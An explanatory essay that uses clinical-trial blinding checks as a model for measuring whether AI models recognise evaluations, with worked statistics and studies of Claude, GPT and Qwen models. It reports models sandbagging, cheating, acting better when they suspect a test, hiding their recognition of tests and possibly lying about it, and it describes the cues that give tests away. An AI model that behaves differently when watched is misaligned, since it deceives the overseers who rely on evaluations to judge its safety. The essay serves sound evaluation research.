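# Clinical trial blinding checks as a model for measuring evaluation awareness in AI

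## Blinding in clinical trials and test recognition in AI models

Blinding, or masking, means keeping the people in a clinical trial from knowing which treatment a participant is getting. Evaluation awareness is an AI model's ability to tell a test from real use. A patient who knows the treatment may behave differently because of it, as may a model that recognises a test, and the measurement then mixes the thing under study with the effect of knowing. Trialists check whether blinding has worked by asking participants which treatment they think they received, and they summarise the answers with statistics called blinding indices. AI evaluators have started asking models a similar question, but they have no settled way of interpreting the replies.

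### The randomised trial

A randomised trial assigns participants by chance to treatment groups, called arms. In the simplest design, one arm takes a drug and the other takes a placebo, an inert copy that looks and tastes the same. Chance makes the arms roughly alike at the start, so a difference at the end is evidence that the drug caused it, as long as nothing else came to differ during the trial. *Blinding in Clinical Trials* (Monaghan, Agudelo and colleagues, 2021) points out that randomisation does not stop staff from treating the arms differently during the trial or interpreting the outcomes differently afterwards. Trials use blinding to guard against these differences.

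Blinding goes back to the eighteenth century. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a guide to the standard checklist for reporting trials, gives the usual credit to Benjamin Franklin. He blindfolded people so they could not tell when he was applying mesmerism, a popular healing technique of the time, and so showed that it was a sham.

Trialists also hide upcoming assignments, which is called allocation concealment. A doctor who knows that the next patient will get the placebo might hold back someone who is very sick, and the arms would then differ from the outset. Opaque sealed envelopes or a central computer prevent this, and Hopewell and colleagues hold that any trial can conceal allocation. Blinding begins after assignment, and some trials cannot do it at all. For example, participants in a trial comparing the pain of drawing blood from the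 ear or the thumb know which site was used.

A trial can blind participants, carers, outcome assessors and data analysts. Monaghan and colleagues count as many as 11 groups that can be blinded, including pharmacists and the people who write the manuscript. The term "double blind" does not specify which groups were blinded. An author survey covering 200 trials reported as double blind found 18 different combinations, so Hopewell and colleagues want trial reports to name each blinded group.

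### How knowing the arm biases a result

Suppose 200 people with insomnia enter a trial. A hundred take a new sleeping pill, a hundred take a matching placebo, and each morning everyone rates the night's sleep from 0 to 10. Unlike the placebo, the pill tends to leave the mouth dry.

A participant who wakes with a dry mouth may conclude that they took the real pill, expect to have slept well, and rate the night a 7 instead of a 6. Such expectations widen the gap in ratings between the drug and placebo groups even if the drug has no effect on sleep.

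Knowing who got which treatment also changes what people do, and this can bias the result in the opposite direction. Someone who suspects a placebo may buy a remedy at the pharmacy, which narrows the gap between the arms if it works. Monaghan and colleagues describe sympathetic staff who have the same effect by giving patients in the control arm some other effective treatment. Dropout can bias the result in either direction, depending on the analysis. Suppose the worst sleepers in the placebo arm guess their arm and leave. Analyzing only those who stay makes the pill look weaker than it is, because they sleep better than the whole arm would have. Counting every leaver as a treatment failure makes the pill look stronger.

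Knowing which arm each patient is in can also bias whoever judges the outcome. An interviewer who knows may hear "not too bad" as improvement from one patient and as politeness from another. An analyst who knows may pick the week in which the pill looked best, or find reasons to exclude patients with inconvenient results. Sleep ratings are subjective enough to allow these biases. Hopewell and colleagues think blinding the assessors is unlikely to matter when the outcome is death from any cause. However, Monaghan and colleagues note that even time to death can shift indirectly, for instance through how closely staff follow patients up.

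### Asking participants to guess

Unblinding occurs when a blinded person learns or correctly infers which arm of the trial a participant is in. Sometimes a doctor breaks the code deliberately because a patient is in danger and the staff need to know what the patient took. More often, people infer the arm from clues, most obviously side effects. Monaghan and colleagues also mention participants who found each other on social media and worked out their arms together. Trial designers try to prevent such inferences, for example by using an "active placebo" that imitates the drug's side effects.

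Trialists use a questionnaire to find out how much information about treatment assignments has leaked to participants. In the insomnia trial, the questionnaire would only need to ask participants which treatment they think they received. Each answer is a treatment guess. The 200 participants might reply as follows.

| Arm | Guessed drug | Guessed placebo | Don't know | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
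| Drug | 60 | 20 | 20 | 100 |
| Placebo | 30 | 45 | 25 | 100 |

Of the 155 people who guessed, 105 (68%) were right, compared with about half expected by chance. The guess "drug" was also twice as common in the drug arm as in the placebo arm, so participants had some clue to their treatment. Dry mouth is the likely clue, but the table is not enough to confirm this.

Now suppose the placebo arm had answered exactly as the drug arm did, with 60 guesses of drug, 20 of placebo and 20 don't-knows. Three quarters of the guessers in the drug arm would still be right, but only a quarter of those in the placebo arm would be, so the guesses would be unrelated to which treatment people had taken. A trialist who looked only at the drug arm would mistake this same-guess pattern for failed blinding. A blinding index reduces such a table to a number, and the indices in use differ in how they treat the don't-knows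 and in whether they score each arm separately.

### Evaluation and deployment

AI developers also have a measurement problem, because they want to learn before release how a language model will behave in deployment, or real use. To find out, they measure the model in test runs called evaluations. Language models produce text and, when they work as agents, also run commands and operate software. O'Brien notes in *Evaluation Awareness* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all tie decisions about deployment and safeguards to risk thresholds that evaluations inform. Developers have other evidence too. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes fixed evaluations alongside monitoring during training and deployment, and audits that try to provoke bad behaviour.

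Some evaluations measure capability, such as whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. Others measure propensity, or what a model tends to do, such as whether it conceals things from its user or resists being shut down. O'Brien describes how awareness of being tested could distort the results of both. A model might deliberately fail a capability test to hide a dangerous skill, which evaluators call sandbagging. On a propensity test, it might act more honest or cooperative than it would in deployment.

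As in the insomnia trial, a subject's awareness does not by itself determine the direction of the bias, and the error can also make a model look worse than it is. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) point out that a model may also behave badly in a simulation because nothing there has consequences. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how agents handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety evaluations with how they made comparable decisions in production. All six models did worse in the evaluations.

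*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), a report from the UK government's AI Security Institute, divides the cues that can reveal a test into those in the task and those in the environment. In the institute's tests, one model simulated the user and the computer system while another worked as a research assistant. Without detailed guidance, the simulating model invented suspiciously convenient tools and supplied output that looked fake. The institute reduced these environment cues by copying the tools and request patterns of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant.

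Task cues are harder to remove. Many of the situations that worry evaluators, such as an AI having the chance to sabotage safety research, hardly ever occur in deployment yet, so a well-informed model has reason to be suspicious of them. Souly and colleagues add that if the same tasks did occur in deployment, the model would probably be just as suspicious of them there, so the evaluation would still represent deployment fairly.

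Layout can also be a cue. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) found that some open-weight models labelled deployment requests as tests when the requests were formatted like benchmark questions.

### Recognising a test, thinking about it and acting on it

The phrase "the model knows it is in a test" can mean that the model can tell evaluation from deployment when asked, that it raises the possibility of a test without being asked, or that it behaves differently because it recognizes the test. Li and colleagues use "evaluation awareness" to mean only the ability to tell evaluation from deployment.

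Li and colleagues measure that ability by showing a model a transcript and asking several questions about where it came from. P(eval) is the share of those questions to which the model answers that the transcript comes from an evaluation. Across many transcripts, they report the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen evaluation transcript has a higher P(eval) than a randomly chosen deployment transcript. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

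To see whether a model thinks about testing unprompted, evaluators read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its answer. Awareness that the model states there or in its answer is called verbalised awareness. A model can also have latent awareness, which it never states but which shows in its behaviour or its activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. Researchers train linear probes, which are simple classifiers, on these activations to detect properties such as "this is a test". In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), such probes separated evaluation prompts from deployment prompts in all six models studied, with an AUROC above 0.7 at each model's best layer.

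A model's failure to mention that it is being evaluated is therefore poor evidence that it doesn't recognize the evaluation. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, which describes the company's tests of that model, includes results from the UK institute. The model mentioned evaluation in only 2.3% of interactions, but when shown two conversations, it picked out the evaluation 80% of the time.

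A model can also recognise a test without changing its behaviour. When Hsu and Arnesen told models only that they were in an evaluation, success rates did not change significantly. Telling them what the evaluation was testing changed success rates substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated objective was correct. A quick experiment by the LessWrong writer peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, suggests that the effect of being told about a test varies between models. Telling Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, in one added line, that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour cut its cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The same line cut the rate of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. The comparison used a single environment, and peralice calls the work very tentative.

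Nayan and colleagues tested 15 correlations among such measures across up to 37 open-weight models and found only one that was significant. With so few models, the tests could easily miss a modest correlation, so the result is better evidence against a strong link than against a weak one. It is still a reason not to treat a high recognition score as a measure of changed behaviour.

Steering is a more direct way to check whether awareness affects behaviour. Researchers change a model's activations while it runs to strengthen or weaken a property the activations represent. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic recorded activations on pairs of prompts, one indicating a test and one not, and suppressed the difference between the two sets of activations during evaluations. If behaviour changes more than it does under random interventions of similar size, the representation was probably influencing it, which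 a probe alone cannot show.

### Apollo Research and Claude Opus 4.6

Early in 2026, evaluation awareness kept an outside evaluator from reaching any conclusion about a model's alignment. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception and other signs of misalignment (behaviour at odds with what the developer intends), received an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January and another on 26 January. In preliminary tests, Apollo found no egregious misalignment but did find high levels of verbalised evaluation awareness. It judged that it could learn little about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments, which it expected to take a long time, so it gave no formal assessment. In a summary it co-wrote for Anthropic's system card, Apollo asked that nobody treat the testing as evidence for or against the model's alignment.

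Apollo did not show that awareness had changed the model's behaviour. After remarking on the test, a well-aligned model would be expected to behave well, but so would a model that behaves well only under observation. Telling the two apart would have taken time, and Anthropic had published the system card by 6 February.

By contrast, the UK institute, which tested an early snapshot of the same model over three working days, reported that it had found no sabotage of safety research but warned that evaluation awareness complicated the validity of the result. In the statements Anthropic published, neither group estimated how much awareness might have changed its findings or specified a level of awareness at which a finding should no longer count.

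## What in a trial corresponds to what in an AI evaluation

The insomnia trial's table of guesses has a standard layout, which *Unmasking three blinding indices for randomized controlled trials* (Muñoz Laguna, Kolahi and Bang, 2025) uses to compare blinding indices. An evaluator can build the same table for a model, with rows for evaluation and deployment and columns for the model's judgement of "test" or "real".

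| In a clinical trial | In an AI evaluation |
|---|---|
| Arm: drug or placebo | Setting: evaluation or deployment |
| Participant | Model run: one pass of the model through one task |
| Treatment guess: "I think I got the drug" | Judgement: "I think this is a test" |
| Side effect that gives the arm away, such as a dry mouth | Giveaway cue, such as a web address containing the word "mock" |
| Outcome, such as a sleep rating | Measured behaviour, such as how often the model sabotages a task |

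The loosest match is between trial participants and evaluation runs. Running one model a thousand times is more like observing one patient a thousand times than like enrolling a thousand patients. The runs can show precisely how that model behaves, but they reveal little about other models.

It is not always clear what counts as one run. In the UK institute's sabotage tests, the model simulating the user could return the conversation to an earlier point and try again, often after the tested model had refused or remarked on the test. A single scenario could therefore split into several branches, only some of which contained such a remark. Because there is no settled way to count these cases, Souly and colleagues report the rate of such remarks on the last branch, the rate on any branch and the average over all branches.

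### The argument in three premises

The case for borrowing the trialists' methods rests on three premises.

1. An evaluation predicts deployment only if the model's behaviour does not depend on its belief about which setting it is in.
2. Evaluators can measure that belief.
3. The more closely the belief tracks the true setting, the greater the threat to the prediction.

"Belief" here can mean any internal state that responds to cues about the setting. *The Human Substitution Test as a Terminal Diagnosis for AI Evaluations* gives the example of Volkswagen, which programmed cars to detect emissions tests and pollute less during them. The cars had no beliefs in the ordinary sense, but their test results were still a poor guide to their emissions in normal driving.

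The condition in Premise 1 is slightly too strict. A model that always suspects a test may behave the same way in both settings, even if the suspicion affects what it does.

Some conclusions hold even when a model behaves differently in tests and in deployment. If a model writes a working exploit during a test, it can write one, whatever it believed at the time. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) separates such existence claims from claims about how often a model does something in deployment. A difference in behaviour weakens claims about frequency and can overturn a claim that the rate stays below a safety limit. Test results can also be a poor guide to deployment when the model doesn't suspect a test. For example, an agent that took every ten-minute test for real work may still cut corners on week-long tasks.

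A measure of the belief (premise 2) must detect whatever state drives the behaviour. A direct question may fail because the model answers strategically or only thinks about tests when asked. A probe may detect the layout of benchmark questions instead of the belief. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, probe readings and stated awareness hardly agreed from prompt to prompt, so they cannot both be good measures of a single belief.

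If every instrument failed, evaluators could still compare behaviour across settings directly. Vishwarupe and colleagues define the Evaluation Differential as the rate of a behaviour in test-like contexts minus its rate in deployment-like ones. This measure requires no claim about belief, but it needs a deployment-like version of the task, which evaluators often lack.

A simplified case shows when closer tracking (premise 3) matters. Suppose that in each run a model takes the situation either for a test or for real use, and that nothing else relevant differs between the settings. It deceives its user in 2% of the runs it takes for tests and 12% of those it takes for real. It takes 80% of evaluation runs for tests, but only 10% of deployment runs. The overall rates of deception are then:

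- Evaluation: 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 12% = 4%
- Deployment: 0.1 × 2% + 0.9 × 12% = 11%

A developer with a limit of 10% would approve this model on the evaluation result and then exceed the limit in deployment. In general, the evaluation rate minus the deployment rate is

(t − d) × (a − r)

where t and d are the shares of evaluation and deployment runs that the model takes for tests, and a and r are its rates of the behaviour when it believes it is in a test and in real use. Here that is 0.7 × −10 percentage points, or −7 points.

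Because the formula is a product, the gap is zero if either factor is zero. If the model also took 80% of deployment runs for tests, it would deceive users 4% of the time in both settings. Ivanov, who designs alignment evaluations, makes this point in a forum comment, calling suspicion in deployment an acceptable by-product if the model can't tell the settings apart. Similarly, Muñoz Laguna and colleagues note that the bias in trials is often numerically negligible when beliefs are independent of the arm. A model that always recognised tests would also show no gap if it behaved the same way whatever it believed, so premise 3 fails for such a model.

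Souly and colleagues warn that a model might sabotage research only when it is highly confident that nobody would catch it. Such a model could be dangerous in the few runs where it was sure, even if it confused evaluation with deployment in nearly all the others.

### The missing deployment arm

Trialists observe both randomised arms, and blinding protects the comparison between them. In most AI evaluations, evaluators observe only the test setting. They measure a rate there and extrapolate it to deployment, without having randomly assigned runs to the two settings. They also hope the settings do not differ, whereas trialists usually hope to find a difference between arms.

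The evaluator's problem is therefore external validity, which *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) describes as whether a causal relationship holds across different people, settings, treatments and outcomes. Trials face this problem too, such as when doctors apply a result to patients unlike those in the study, and a successful blinding check does not solve it. The guidelines cover randomised AI evaluations, but the participants in those are the people using the AI. Tests of a model's own behaviour are seldom randomised in this way.

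More test runs can't replace the missing arm. Vishwarupe and colleagues prove that even an average over both kinds of context can't reveal a difference in behaviour between them. Suppose one model shows a behaviour in every test-like context and in no deployment-like context, while another shows it half the time in both. With equal numbers of each context, both models average 50%. An evaluator has to estimate the rate in each kind of context separately to tell the models apart.

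### Tasks that differ in more than the label

In the insomnia trial, the pill and the placebo looked the same and the patients came from one pool. Evaluation and deployment tasks often differ in subject, length and layout, so a change in behaviour may come from the task rather than from the model's belief that it is being tested. These differences can also distort measures of recognition. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* found that linear probes responded overwhelmingly to the structured formats typical of benchmarks and did not generalise across free-form prompts.

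Paired prompts remove some of these differences. For *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) wrote 150 pairs of harmful requests, with one request in each pair naming a real institution and the other an invented one. One pair asked for a forged transcript from Stanford University or from "Test University". The model QwQ-32B complied with 36.2% of the requests naming real institutions and 69.7% of those naming invented ones. The paired requests still differ in content, though. A forged transcript from a university that doesn't exist is of little use to a fraudster, so a model might comply more readily without considering whether it was in a test.

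Souly and colleagues instead started with deployment logs from their own institute's use of Claude Code. They used a language model to summarise the tasks, then ran those tasks again in their simulator. Most models did worse than chance at telling the simulation from the original, and the best reached 62%. The match was imperfect because all the logs came from Claude Sonnet 4.5, while each model judged simulated runs of its own.

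When the institute ran its sabotage scenarios in the same simulator, every model tested this way still found them more test-like than real use, which suggests that the task itself was the remaining cue. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* likewise found that awareness depended on how plausible the task was, not how realistic the scenario was. Some tasks exist only as tests, so evaluators cannot build a defensible deployment version of them. Vishwarupe and colleagues classify claims about deployment that are based on such tasks as undetermined.

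### A subject that evaluators can copy and developers have trained

Some differences favour the evaluator. *The Human Substitution Test as a Terminal Diagnosis for AI Evaluations* points out that researchers can inspect a model's internals, rerun a test without the model remembering it, and restrict what it knows about its situation. A trialist can't repeat the same night with the same patient to remove a cue such as dry mouth, but an evaluator can rerun a prompt with one cue removed. The evaluator can also keep the prompt unchanged and suppress the model's internal representation of testing. Either experiment gives direct evidence about whether the model's behaviour depends on believing it is being tested.

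The same essay lists reasons testing a model may be harder than testing a person. A model might notice statistical patterns or odd timing that people would miss. Useful agents also work with conversation histories, connected tools and current events, so a convincing test has to fake all of these, and one wrong detail can expose it.

Most trial participants have little to gain from hiding their guess about which treatment they received, but a model trying to pass a safety test would have a reason to claim that it thought the situation was real.

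A model's judgement also involves more than choosing between two arms. Trial participants usually know what the possible treatments are, but a model has to work out both whether there is a test and what the test measures. In *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal*, Qwen3-32B complied more often when it reasoned that the user was testing its ability to follow instructions than when it reasoned that the user was testing its boundaries. The gap was 24 to 46 percentage points, which a single "test" column would hide.

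Training further complicates the comparison, because patients don't normally study thousands of earlier trials before they enrol. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* compared early and late versions of a model from one training run and put evaluation awareness at 2% in the early version and 20.6% in the late one. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* examined two Olmo models at successive stages of training and found that their activations already separated test prompts from deployment prompts before fine-tuning. The separation improved after the first round of fine-tuning and then levelled off.

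A leak in one trial usually affects only that trial, but a model can carry what it learned in training into every later evaluation. *Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations* lists limiting what models learn about evaluations during training as one mitigation.

### The Hawthorne effect as a rival analogy

Abdelnabi and Salem compare test awareness to the Hawthorne effect, in which people change their behaviour because they know someone is studying them. The effect is named after Western Electric's Hawthorne Works, a telephone-equipment factory near Chicago where researchers tested how lighting affected output between 1924 and 1927.

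The Hawthorne effect, in which being observed changes people's behaviour, is a better analogy than blinding for an evaluation with only one arm. Observation can affect everyone in a study, shifting the overall level of a behaviour without changing the difference between arms. Berkhout, Berbra and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and evaluating the Hawthorne effect in primary care*, suspected this in a 2015 trial of posters and pamphlets promoting flu vaccination. Uptake rose in both arms while public health data indicated a fall. If observation raised uptake equally in both arms, the trial could still show whether the posters and pamphlets worked, but it would overestimate uptake in ordinary practice. AI evaluators need the second kind of estimate, of how often a model shows a behaviour in ordinary use.

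The analogy with the Hawthorne effect fits less well in other respects. Researchers told the Hawthorne workers about each change in the lighting, whereas a model usually has to infer that it is being tested. The Hawthorne effect also has no counterpart to the treatment guess in a blinding check, so it offers no way to score how well a model tells evaluation from deployment. Being observed doesn't distinguish the two settings either, because developers also monitor deployed models.

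The Hawthorne factory studies are weak evidence for the effect named after them. In the popular account, output rose after every change in the lighting, even when the room became dimmer. Experts believed the data were lost, and nobody had formally analysed them, until Levitt and List found them in archives in Milwaukee and Boston. In *Was there Really a Hawthorne Effect at the Hawthorne Plant?* (2009), they concluded that the remarkable patterns in existing descriptions of the data were "entirely fictional".

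Researchers had made all the lighting changes on Mondays. Output rose sharply on those days, but it followed the same pattern on Mondays when the lighting stayed the same. Output also fell when the experiments paused for the summer, as if the effect were wearing off, but the next summer it fell in all three rooms, including two that had already left the experiment.

Levitt and List did find hints of a subtler effect. Output was 3–4% higher during experimentation than before it, but the difference disappeared with finer controls for room and month. Workers also seemed to respond more to artificial light than to daylight, although a one-standard-deviation change in artificial light raised output by less than 1%.

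Later evidence is mixed. *Systematic review of the Hawthorne effect* (McCambridge, Witton and Elbourne, 2014) covered 19 studies designed to look for the effect, 12 of which found at least some statistically significant evidence of it. When the studies with yes-or-no outcomes were pooled, research participation raised the odds of the measured behaviour by 17% (odds ratio 1.17). For the five randomised trials in that analysis, the odds ratio was 1.06, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.98 to 1.14, which is consistent with no effect.

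The studies differed so much in what they did and found that the reviewers advised caution about the pooled figures and doubted that there was a single effect to estimate. They called for new concepts, and *Research participation effects* (McCambridge, Kypri and Elbourne, 2014) proposed the broader term in its title. AI evaluators cannot take a reliable figure from this literature to adjust their results. Even the direction of the effect can vary between models. When Abdelnabi and Salem suppressed test awareness, one of their three models complied with more harmful requests and the other two with fewer.

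## Ways to find out what a participant or a model believes

The answer options on a trial's questionnaire affect what trialists learn about participants' beliefs. An evaluator can ask a model the same kind of question, read its chain of thought, examine its activations, or watch for behaviour that depends on its belief. In the models studied so far, these methods often give conflicting results.

### Questionnaire formats in trials

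The simplest questionnaire offers two answers, drug or placebo, and everyone has to choose. Muñoz Laguna and colleagues give the example of a Chinese trial of acupuncture for nerve damage caused by diabetes. All 42 people who had real acupuncture guessed that it was real, and so did 19 of the 21 who had a sham version. With only two possible answers, the counts don't show how many people were convinced and how many had a slight hunch.

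A "don't know" option lets people admit that they have no idea, but it also lets people with a hunch avoid stating it. Some trials add degrees of certainty, so people can answer that they strongly or somewhat believe they received either treatment, or that they don't know. When a Swiss trial of spinal manual therapy used this format with its outcome assessors, 64 of the 80 answers were "don't know" and none were "strongly believe".

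A US trial of statins, which lower cholesterol, used the same five answers, then asked participants who had said "don't know" to guess anyway. The trial, published in 1994, recorded answers from 416 participants, about two thirds of them on a statin. At first 253 of them (61%) said they didn't know, and all but seven of those guessed when asked again. The table below shows how often each group was right, calculated from the counts in Muñoz Laguna and colleagues' tutorial. The last column gives the share of correct guesses expected if guesses were unrelated to treatment, given the size of the arms and how many people guessed each way.

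| Answer | People | Correct | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly believe | 61 | 75% | 61% |
| Somewhat believe | 102 | 64% | 52% |
| Don't know, then guessed | 246 | 50% | 49% |

People who volunteered a belief did better than chance, unlike those who first said "don't know" and had to be pushed to guess. A trialist who left out the "don't know" group would report that 68% of guesses were right, but including that group's second-round guesses would lower the figure to 57%. It would also reduce the difference between the arms in the share guessing "statin" from 28 percentage points to 13, although the same people had the same clues.

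So most people here who said they didn't know really didn't, though 246 guesses are too few to rule out a little hidden knowledge. Elsewhere, participants may say "don't know" out of politeness or caution, and asking them again is an easy way to check. Judging by the figures on stated awareness below, a language model's answer to the second question can be very different from its answer to the first.

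### Asking the model directly

Needham, Edkins and colleagues introduced the method that later studies followed in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). They showed nine frontier models conversation transcripts and asked whether each transcript came from an evaluation or deployment. Li and colleagues report that the test used 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. The best AUROC was 0.83 overall and 0.95 on agentic transcripts, in which a model uses tools to work through a task.

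For EvalDetectBench, Li and colleagues kept the forced choice but changed the rest of the design. They used 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from deployment. The deployment transcripts were mostly donated coding sessions and public chats. For the agentic evaluations, they had each model produce its own transcripts so that it would not judge another model's work.

They wrote or adapted 20 questions. Seventeen ask fairly directly whether the interaction is a test. The other three ask indirectly, for instance whether the person making the request already seems to know what a good answer looks like. None offers "don't know" as an answer. Instead, P(eval) serves as a rough measure of certainty, and with five questions it can take only six values.

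Needham and colleagues picked five questions that worked well on one model, GPT-4.1, and used them on all the others. Li and colleagues chose a separate set for each model. They set aside a fifth of the transcripts, tried all 21,699 combinations of up to five questions, and kept the one with the highest AUROC. Choosing from so many combinations inflates the score on the transcripts used to choose, so they also checked the method on other transcripts. With at least three or four questions, the tailored sets still matched or beat the fixed set, and they reached an AUROC of about 0.90 for Claude Opus 4.6.

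Using the fixed set instead of questions chosen for each model lowered AUROC by up to 0.08 for some models and not at all for others. One question was chosen for five of the six models but did no better than chance on the sixth, GPT-5.4. An evaluator who asks two models identical questions may therefore be measuring how well the wording suits each model.

Across 12 models, AUROC ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model scored highest in each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, and the four open-weight models scored between 0.78 and 0.81. All 12 came out between April 2025 and March 2026, so the strongest current models would probably score above this range.

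Different questions can also measure different beliefs. On tasks from two benchmarks of practical work, GPT-5.4 almost always answered that the motive was to get something done rather than to measure performance. When asked where the same transcripts came from, it usually answered that the source was a benchmark. Both answers can be right, since a benchmark may consist of real work. The instructions for one of these tasks, a spreadsheet exercise, mentioned that someone would grade the final message. Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro treated this as decisive evidence of a test, while GPT-5.4 reasoned that real workplaces review work too. Averaging over questions hides such disagreements.

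A model's answer may also depend on when it is asked. A judge reading a finished transcript sees the conversation from outside and knows how it went, whereas the model in the conversation had to act before it knew. In preliminary tests of Qwen3-32B and gpt-oss-120b, switching to the outside view changed the results no more than repeating the same test did. Those tests used only opening prompts, so they don't settle whether hindsight matters in long agentic tasks.

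### The transcript's writer as a hidden clue

An evaluator also has to decide which model's deployment transcripts to use. Li and colleagues had six models judge one another's coding sessions, with about 50 sessions for each pairing. The identity of the model that wrote the session explained 11.25% of the variance in P(eval). It should have explained none, because every session came from deployment. Every judge rated Claude Opus 4.5's sessions the least test-like.

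The cause could have been the tasks that Claude's users bring or the way Claude replies to them. To separate the two, Li and colleagues cut each session down to the user's first message and the first reply. With the original replies, Opus 4.5's sessions had the lowest average P(eval) of the six, at 0.57. When the judges wrote their own replies to the same messages, those sessions had the highest, at 0.49. Relative to the other sessions, Claude's style had lowered P(eval) by more than its unusually test-like tasks had raised it.

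This affects the headline figures because a deployment pool full of Claude sessions makes a judge look better at recognising deployment. Li and colleagues found that replacing the end of a session with text from the judge did not help. Even after they regenerated the last nine messages, the writer's identity still explained about 10% of the variance. To fix this, they prefer using deployment transcripts from the judge's own model family.

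A new model may have no deployment transcripts before release, so they also offer a partial correction. They group the deployment transcripts by the model family that wrote them and by type, chat or agentic. They then measure how many standard deviations each P(eval) is from its group's average, convert that to a score on the scale of the judge's own family, and average the two scores, giving the original a weight of 0.9 and the converted score 0.1. Suppose a transcript scores 0.8 in a group with an average of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 0.2, and the judge's own family has an average of 0.5 and the same standard deviation. The transcript is half a standard deviation above its group's average, which converts to 0.6. The corrected score is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.78.

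This small change raised AUROC by 0.03 to 0.07 and brought the results for all six models tested closer to those for same-family transcripts. Part of the gain may come from breaking ties. With so few possible scores, many evaluation and deployment transcripts tie, and AUROC counts a tie as half a success. The correction alters only the deployment scores, so lowering one slightly can turn a tie into a full success whether or not the writer's style affected the original score. Li and colleagues call the method pragmatic and give no error bounds for it.

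### Priming and dishonest answers

Asking a model whether it is being tested may introduce the idea. A trial participant already knows that there are two arms, but a model doing routine work may not have considered the possibility of a test.

Five models judged 976 of the conversations from Needham and colleagues' collection by their opening prompts. When asked for a yes or no, four of the five identified most of the tests but also called most of the real conversations tests. Asking for a probability between 0 and 1 produced the same bias toward answering "test". Agreement between the two formats on individual conversations, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect agreement), ranged from 0.16 to 0.75 depending on the model. One model answered 25 times per conversation instead of five, and the extra answers did not improve agreement, so noise probably doesn't fully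 explain the differences.

Asking an open question about the user's real motive, and having a second model check the reply for any mention of testing, reduced the lean without improving accuracy. Even this question primed the models. In early runs they labelled about a quarter of the conversations as tests because they treated the request to guess someone's motive as a test question. The second model then needed instructions to ignore mentions of testing that rested on that reason.

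Another approach checks, without asking a question, whether the model is more likely to begin its output with a word like "test" or one like "real". It mostly failed for technical reasons. For example, DeepSeek R1 splits "Evaluation" into "E" and "valuation", so the method was measuring how likely the model was to begin with the letter E.

Li and colleagues report AUROC rather than raw P(eval) mainly to guard against priming. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose two evaluation transcripts score 0.8 and 0.6, and two deployment transcripts score 0.4 and 0.2. Both evaluation scores exceed both deployment scores, so the AUROC is 1. If priming adds 0.2 to every score, the order and the AUROC stay the same, even though one deployment transcript now scores 0.6 and would be classified as an evaluation at a cut-off of 0.5.

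The protection fails if priming affects some transcripts more than others. If it raises only the more ambiguous deployment transcript's score, from 0.4 to 0.7, that transcript scores higher than one of the evaluations and the AUROC drops to 0.75. Li and colleagues acknowledge this problem and say they cannot measure it, because every version of their method involves asking. Even uniform priming can lower the AUROC once scores reach the top of the scale. If every transcript scores 1, they all tie and the AUROC is 0.5.

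AUROC also doesn't measure a model's overall level of suspicion. A model that scored every test at 1 and every real conversation at 0.8 would have a perfect AUROC, even though it also strongly suspected the real conversations of being tests. The bias formula given earlier requires the shares of evaluation and deployment runs that a model takes for tests, which can't be calculated from AUROC.

AUROC doesn't protect against lying either. Li and colleagues treat the answers to direct questions as an upper bound on awareness, reasoning that a model that can't recognise a test when asked is unlikely to do so unasked. This assumes that the model answers honestly, which neither they nor earlier researchers have tested. If the model might lie, its answers are closer to a lower bound. A model that recognised every test but denied it half the time would have an AUROC of 0.75, the same as an honest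 model that was much worse at recognising tests. A model that lied consistently would be easier to catch, because it would call tests real and real conversations tests, pushing its AUROC well below 0.5.

### Reading the chain of thought

An evaluator who reads a model's reasoning doesn't have to ask the model anything, so no question can prime it. But the model may notice that it is being tested and write nothing about it.

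The UK institute's figures for Claude Opus 4.6 were 80% recognition and 2.3% disclosure. O'Brien gives the figures for the model's predecessor as 72% and 11%, so recognition rose while disclosure fell. An evaluator who relied only on the models' reasoning would have concluded that the newer model was less aware.

The two percentages have different denominators, however, so subtracting one from the other doesn't give a rate of concealed awareness. The 80% is the share of conversation pairs in which the model correctly identified which one was the evaluation, and guessing would score 50%. If the model recognised some pairs with certainty and guessed on the rest, it recognised 60% of the pairs, compared with 44% for its predecessor. The model was also answering a question, whereas the 2.3% comes from conversations in which nobody had asked.

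When the task is to choose between two conversations and the pairs are random, the share of correct choices estimates the AUROC, which is the chance of putting a random pair in the right order. Read this way, the institute's result is an AUROC of 0.80, compared with 0.89 for the same model in EvalDetectBench. The two figures are reasonably close, given that the transcripts and questions differed.

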